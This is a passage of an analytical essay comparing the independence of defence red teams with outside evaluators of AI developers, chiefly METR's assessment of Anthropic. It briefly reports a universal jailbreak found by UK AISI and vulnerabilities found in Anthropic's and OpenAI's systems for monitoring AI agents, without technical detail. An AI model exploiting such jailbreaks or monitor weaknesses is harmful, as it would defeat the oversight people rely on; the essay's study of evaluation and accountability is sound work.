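Wackenhut had also helped plan the tests its own guards would take. The inspectors recommended that officials reconsider this arrangement, and the department accepted the recommendation.

Eight years later, Y-12 had a similar problem. In August 2012, a month after a security breach at the site, a federal inspector found a written test in a guard's patrol car the night before guards were due to take it. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) found that federal staff had emailed the test to trusted agents, including an official of the company that ran Y-12, so they could check its accuracy. That company passed it to the guards' employer, whose supervisors handed it out with the answers as a study aid. One supervisor had warned colleagues by email that guards shouldn't have the questions in hand during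 an audit. The supervisors said they hadn't meant to cheat, which the Inspector General found hard to believe.

The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the site, blamed a contractor official for abusing the trusted-agent system. The Inspector General thought the deeper cause was that federal security staff at many sites didn't know enough to check such a test, so they had to ask the contractor. This is the better explanation because it explains why new procedures and warnings had not been enough. Testers who lack expertise have to rely on the people they are testing, who then learn what will be in the test.

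### Findings left uncorrected

A red team can stay independent throughout a test and still achieve little if the system's owner ignores its report. In March 2020, the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Followup Audit on Corrective Actions Taken by DoD Components* (DODIG-2020-067) revisited problems from an earlier audit and found that military organisations still weren't consistently fixing the vulnerabilities red teams had identified, or listing them for later repair.

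The auditors recommended that US Southern Command, which covers most of Latin America, rank its unfixed vulnerabilities by risk and deal with the worst immediately. The rest would go into a repair plan approved by the command. The auditors also wanted the Pentagon to work out how many red teams it needed and what training and tools they should have.

An organisation can have good reasons to leave a flaw unfixed. A repair might cost more than the risk justifies, or require the owner to shut down a system that people are using. The auditors accepted delays as long as the command recorded them in a plan. The Pentagon's 2024 instruction, written partly to address gaps the audit had identified, also lets organisations accept a risk if they document the decision.

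An undated listing by the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General, which may be out of date, shows four of the audit's recommendations as open, including the one to Southern Command. Even if every organisation followed the new rules, the red team still couldn't order a repair and could only come back later and use the same vulnerability again.

### The cut to the test office

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, and ended its contractor support. His memo, quoted in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), cited an internal review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions". Hegseth argued that these slowed weapons delivery. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025) reported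 his estimate that the cuts would save $300 million a year.

The office previously had 126 authorised civilian posts. The number of programmes it oversaw fell by about a third, from 265 to 173, according to GAO figures quoted in a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). The number of programmes per civilian post still rose from about two to nearly six.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but left staff with more work than they could handle. Some were overseeing types of weapon they didn't know well. When work on a support contract stopped, staff had trouble getting test data for about two months. They told GAO that the cuts increased the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortfalls.

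Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, wrote to Hegseth in August 2026 that the Pentagon had produced no analysis to justify the cuts. They also argued that it wasn't complying with a law, passed after the memo, that requires the Secretary to request enough money for the Director to do the job. GAO found that the remaining staff weren't keeping up. If they were, Hegseth could reasonably reply that the law doesn't set a number of staff, and that an office with redundant work can lose people without neglecting its duties.

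The smaller office still reports problems. In March 2026 it said that it lacked the data to judge whether the Army's Dark Eagle hypersonic missile worked or could withstand a cyberattack, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Test Office Needs More Data On New Hypersonic Missile* (2026). This suggests that the office has lost capacity more than willingness to publish bad findings. Outsiders may find it hard to tell which it has lost, because a programme that nobody has time to examine also gets no bad reports.

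#### The missing reports

On 30 July 2026 DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, including reports in which it admitted that its red teams couldn't fully imitate the strongest attackers. The Pentagon described the removal as a security measure. Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, relaying a Bloomberg story, reported that the office's director, Amy Henninger, had ordered the removal because other countries could use AI to find American weaknesses in the reports.

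POGO (2026), a watchdog group, replied that the removal appeared to break federal laws on public reporting. On 17 August it found the files still on the website, without links, and published its own copies. It is reasonable to worry that an AI model could piece together small details from thousands of pages, but hiding reports that anyone could have copied for years does little to keep them from a foreign government. Withholding future reports would give more protection but also do the public more harm.

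The public version had already become less informative under the previous administration. The office moved many performance details into a restricted edition for officials and lawmakers, as Breaking Defense reported at the time.

### Law, custom and goodwill

The firmest legal protections are specific enough for an outsider to check. The Senate confirms the Director, contractors can't run operational tests of systems they worked on, and Congress gets an annual report, with an unclassified version. The law also requires enough staff, but "enough" is vague, and Hegseth was able to cut three-quarters of the civilian posts with a memo.

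Certification, accreditation and the tracking of findings rest on the Pentagon's own rules. These bind the services, but senior officials can change them.

An opposing force's freedom to win depends mostly on custom. Kernan promised Van Riper that freedom, but the controllers withdrew it when Blue got into trouble. Public access to the annual reports also seemed secure because the office had provided it for decades. POGO argues that the law requires this access, but the office removed the links.

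A red team depends most on its sponsor's goodwill before and after the test. Before it, a programme can supply accurate documents promptly or make the testers wait for poor ones. Afterwards, the network's owner can repair a flaw or accept the risk. Congress could withhold money from a programme that ignored its test results, but a red team has no such power.

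## Can an AI developer's outside testers be independent of it?

An act of Congress gives the Pentagon's test office access to weapons data. Outside testers of AI models mostly get their access from the developer, which decides what to show them and whether to invite them back. The table compares the main kinds of AI tester against the four powers from defence testing.

| Tester | Who chooses it | Who pays | Who sets the plan | Who controls the findings |
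|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Contractors, such as Irregular | Developer | Developer | Both, by agreement | Depends on the contract |
| Non-profits, such as METR | Developer invites; the non-profit can refuse | Donors, though developers supply free use of their models | Non-profit picks its methods; developer can withhold data | Non-profit writes the conclusions; developer can redact evidence |
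| Government bodies, such as UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Government, if the developer cooperates | Taxpayers | Government body, within the access it gets | Government body, within the terms it agreed |

Company staff know a model best but are the least independent. An internal audit team or a senior risk officer could give them some protection from colleagues who want to release it. But when Stelling and colleagues scored twelve safety policies, seven got 0% on involving internal audit. The median score on having a dedicated risk executive was also 0%, although Anthropic got 75%. The scores cover only published commitments, so some companies may have auditors that their policies don't mention.

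A contractor's client can take next year's work elsewhere. A non-profit that refuses payment avoids that pressure but can still lose its access.

### METR at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 shows how the four powers are divided in practice. METR was measuring how much AI had sped up Anthropic's own research, not whether a model could help someone build a weapon. But it faced a problem that people testing for weapons capabilities also face: the company owned nearly all the evidence.

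METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people working on its assessment of Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, or about half a person-year in total, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and staff use of AI. METR took no money from Anthropic but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data.

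*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR did not ask for or receive access to those models, so it could check Anthropic's reasoning but largely had to trust Anthropic's measurements. METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data. METR got more access than it had expected.

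Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. A speed-up of 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up.

The main public evidence is a combined benchmark score, which METR estimated had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

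#### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the assessment, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers".

METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. It included a table of the evidence it couldn't discuss, which Bot Mutiny summarises as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers therefore know roughly what kinds of evidence are missing, but not how much that evidence should narrow the public range, which runs from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling.

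METR had been much more comfortable with Anthropic's earlier redactions. In October 2025, METR (2025) found the redactions in a report on sabotage risks justified on balance. The following March, METR (2026) reviewed five redactions in a similar report on Opus 4.6 and thought that revealing the material would do Anthropic some harm and teach the public little about the risk. The right to redact did much more damage in November, when the subject was the company's research itself. METR recorded Anthropic's reasons without endorsing them, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as Brinsa reports.

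On 27 November the chair of a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White (2026) conceded that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

Anthropic also changed the plan midway through, dropping a check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer before METR had reached a conclusion. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but as a result an outsider stopped examining a question whose answer could have embarrassed the company.

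#### The dispute over the August report

METR also reviewed Anthropic's public August risk report, which said that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR could read a private version too, which was less definite, according to Brinsa. In that version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and described a speed-up of more than two as plausible, though it considered the central estimate more likely to be too high than too low.

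METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The gap between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. This matters because a developer with if-then commitments has to act once it crosses a threshold and can wait if it is just below. The public learned of the disagreement on 5 November, sixteen weeks after 15 July.

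### Is METR captured?

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was never independent enough for anyone to need to capture it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. It has a staff of only about 35, and the tokens it accepts may be worth millions of dollars. SE Gyges also traces some of METR's money, through a RAND programme, to a foundation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic.

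The funding argument is the weakest of these. SE Gyges concedes there is no proof that the foundation meant the RAND money for METR, and METR has many other donors. METR refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, or at their direction. In August it announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months, so it could probably survive losing any one funder.

Personal ties are harder to dismiss. During the 2026 assessment, a member of METR's team disclosed job talks with Anthropic. The person declined Anthropic's offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work. This response was reasonable, but it is a much weaker protection than the American law that bars a contractor's employees from running operational tests of a weapon they worked on.

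METR depends on Anthropic mainly for access. It acknowledged in November that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It had been more candid in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which described how the need for good working relationships had shaped the process. For example, METR offered companies a "silent exit option", apparently a way to withdraw without publicity. It also left some supporting details out of the public version without marking the omissions. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication but didn't ask for their approval.

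METR has, however, repeatedly published findings unfavorable to Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Much of the argument rested on a staff survey, and METR objected to the survey's small sample and framing. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6.

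METR's *Updates* also record a three-week exercise in March in which a METR staff member attacked some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published similar findings about OpenAI.

The review of the August report is the best evidence against capture. METR revealed that Anthropic's public wording was more reassuring than its private wording, even though METR wanted to keep working with the company. An evaluator that had come to see its job as protecting Anthropic could easily have let "not yet by a factor of 2" pass, since the phrase was literally consistent with the central estimate.

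However, in both reviews METR agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk was low. This agreement is weak evidence either way. Suppose a captured tester would always agree, while an independent one would agree 90% of the time because the risk is usually low. Two agreements would then raise the probability of capture from 50% to only about 55%. It would be much more informative to see what METR did if it thought Anthropic shouldn't release a model the company badly wanted to sell.

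There is therefore strong evidence that METR depends on Anthropic, and this dependence has affected what METR examined and how much it published. There is no comparable evidence that METR changed a conclusion to please Anthropic. That is only mildly reassuring, because an outsider would need the evidence Anthropic redacted to detect such a change. A second evaluator with access to the same data could settle the question much better than another disclosure of METR's friendships.

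### When a testing company helps write the rules

Irregular has a more ordinary commercial interest in the July 2026 security agenda, which three of its staff helped write. Gekker and colleagues disclosed that several of the agenda's recommendations match services Irregular sells. Those recommendations include specifications for top-tier red-teaming, protocols for auditing AI companies, wider security standards, and joint public and private investment in security.

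Irregular could gain from such rules, because requiring outside audits could bring it customers and a detailed specification could favour it if the specification resembles its own methods. Two of the three Irregular authors are co-founders who own shares in the company. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop that produced the agenda's rankings, in which audit protocols came seventh for importance.

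RAND asked independent reviewers with no financial interest in the outcome to look for this kind of bias, and they read the full disclosure before they started. This is a better safeguard than disclosure alone. The manuscript was already finished when they saw it, though, so they could object to a slanted question but couldn't ask the workshop a fairer one.

A testing company that wants to sell more tests has an incentive to exaggerate the need for testing. Capture is a separate problem, in which the company writes a lenient report to keep a client. These incentives don't cancel out, because the same company could call for very demanding standards in public and judge its best customer leniently in private. Nothing in the disclosure shows that Irregular did either.

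The best protection would be to separate advising on a standard from setting its requirements. Irregular's engineers know a great deal about how AI systems fail, so a committee writing a standard should ask for their advice. But it shouldn't let a firm that will sell the resulting tests also decide how many the standard requires.

### Are governments more independent?

Government testers don't need a developer's money, but they may still need its cooperation. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, UK AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of forbidden request. OpenAI then changed its safeguards and reported that its own outside testers had confirmed the final version blocked every verified serious jailbreak for cyberattacks. UK AISI couldn't properly check this, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government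 evals* (2026).

The institute was willing to publish an awkward finding, so there is little sign of capture. Its weakness was that it could not require another test before the release. As Transformer points out, OpenAI had no obligation to listen to the institute's advice.

Governments have interests too. The US government both buys and tests AI. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk by that spring, while the National Security Agency was reportedly using the company's Mythos Preview model. One part of the government might want a harsh assessment of Anthropic and another a favourable one. Britain wants to keep its partnership with the company, which White mentioned in the letter refusing the committee's request.

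Political appointments can matter as much as these interests. The US Commerce Department reportedly chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to direct CAISI, then reversed its decision as he was starting the job. There may have been a good reason, but the head of such a body needs more protection from ministers and officials if the public is to trust findings that are inconvenient to the government. The Pentagon's test director at least holds a post established by statute and is confirmed by the Senate.

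Non-profits can be biased towards alarm. METR exists largely because its founders and donors worry that humanity could lose control of AI, and frightening results may help it raise money. It also receives funding from UK AISI and does paid work for the European AI Office, so it isn't entirely separate from governments. None of this makes its findings wrong, just as a cancer charity's interest in cancer doesn't invalidate its research.

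Because these interests differ, agreement between different types of tester is stronger evidence than agreement between testers of the same type. If METR, which may lean towards alarm, and a company that wants to sell its model both judge a risk to be low, that is better evidence than the company's judgement alone. It would be better still if they had run separate tests instead of relying on the same internal data.

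### The developers' case for keeping control

Anthropic argues for secrecy partly on safety grounds. If its rivals learned how it was improving its models so quickly, they could speed up too, and dangerous abilities might arrive before anyone was ready for them. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, acknowledged in comments quoted by Brinsa that the information is also commercially valuable.

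Both reasons are plausible, but a company with something to hide would give the same ones. Anthropic could reduce suspicion by showing the redacted evidence to a second evaluator or, under strict confidentiality, to a regulator. Its refusal to show the evidence to a parliamentary committee is easier to defend than a refusal to let any official body check it, since legislators may be poorly equipped to protect technical secrets.

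Outside testers also raise a security concern, because each one is another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents from earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near misses and spent more on security afterwards.

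METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers working on an unreleased model know about it, and they refer to it by a codename (METR 2026). Developers themselves have had leaks, including one involving Mythos that Transformer reported in its article on GPT-5.5. Developers therefore have good reason to set security conditions for testers, as they presumably do for their own staff, but security is a poor reason to exclude testers.

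The shortage of experts is harder to solve. Few people can judge whether a training metric is misleading, and many of them work for the companies. Rules that excluded everyone with a past job or a close friend at a developer could leave a team that is impartial but easily fooled. Testers who lack expertise can also become dependent on the people they are testing. At the Y-12 nuclear site, federal officials had to ask contractors to check a test of the guards, and as a result the guards saw it in advance.

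It is probably best to tolerate some past ties but not current ones. A former Anthropic employee could test Anthropic's models after a waiting period if they no longer owned shares in the company, while someone negotiating for a job there would leave the project. METR could also use its new funding to train people who have never worked for a developer, but this will take years.

Speed is the other difficulty. METR's assessment took eleven weeks, and a developer that releases a model every month or two can't stop for that long each time. But shorter evaluations are possible. METR published summaries of tests it had run before the release of GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Testers who already work inside the company can also start long before a release date is set.

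### Moving the four powers

The strongest current rules on outside testing are in the EU's Code of Practice. Developers that sign it must run their own tests on models that could pose severe risks and also have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate them. They can skip the outside evaluation if the new model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early and found no suitable evaluator. A public call open for 20 working days counts as a search.

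The Code limits a developer's power over the plan by not letting a signatory refuse an outside evaluation at will, but the developer still chooses and pays the evaluator. The Code also makes an exception when the search for an evaluator fails, so a developer could avoid outside evaluation by offering terms too poor to attract anyone.

After release, signatories of the Code must give some independent evaluators free access to the model, and can't retaliate against those who follow the rules and publish what they find. This shifts some power over findings from the developer to the evaluators. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign in 2025. Stelling and colleagues explain that signing gives a developer a way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

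California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires less. Large developers must publish a safety policy that describes how they use outside assessors, and must disclose how much outsiders were involved in assessing each new model. These rules affect only the findings, and only slightly, because a developer can comply by reporting that no outsiders took part. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

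According to Transformer, an Illinois bill would go further than SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act by having someone verify whether companies follow their own safety policies. AVERI, a non-profit that promotes audits of AI companies, endorsed the bill in spring 2026, when it was not yet law. Under such a law, developers would no longer judge their own compliance. But the law would do little about vague policies, because an auditor could truthfully report that a company had followed one.

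The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard, which SecureBio uses, is meant to reduce developers' power over evaluations by setting minimum terms for evaluators' independence, their access to models and what they disclose. If enough good evaluators refused to work on worse terms, developers would lose some control over the plan and the findings. But the standard is voluntary, and a developer can hire an evaluator who ignores it. Evaluators also wrote the standard, so it deserves the same scrutiny as Irregular's recommendations, though requiring evaluators to disclose more is unlikely to make them money.

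AVERI has proposed grading audits by how much confidence they justify. Its AI Assurance Levels run from limited checks over a fixed period to continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. The scale would mostly affect the plan, because a developer couldn't call a brief review a full audit. It would also help readers interpret a case like METR's, where access was deep but Anthropic could decline requests. But a grade, like an adversary tier, wouldn't by itself stop the developer from choosing the auditor.

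Anthropic has gone beyond its legal obligations by beginning to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and it wants evaluators to hold no shares in the company they assess. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

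The October terms give Anthropic less power over findings than the terms of the November assessment did, even though METR published that assessment later. The journalist Dmytro Syzov (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto publication and can demand redactions only in narrow categories that it defined beforehand. These include customer data, legally privileged material and model design information. METR can state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic could still withhold a lot under the model design category, so the new terms will matter only if it interprets that category narrowly.

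Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. SE Gyges objects that a bank can't dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access. Gyges is right about the law, but ending access would embarrass Anthropic, because it announced the arrangement publicly and people would ask what METR had found. The risk of embarrassment gives METR some influence for now. A developer that never invited an evaluator in would face much less embarrassment.
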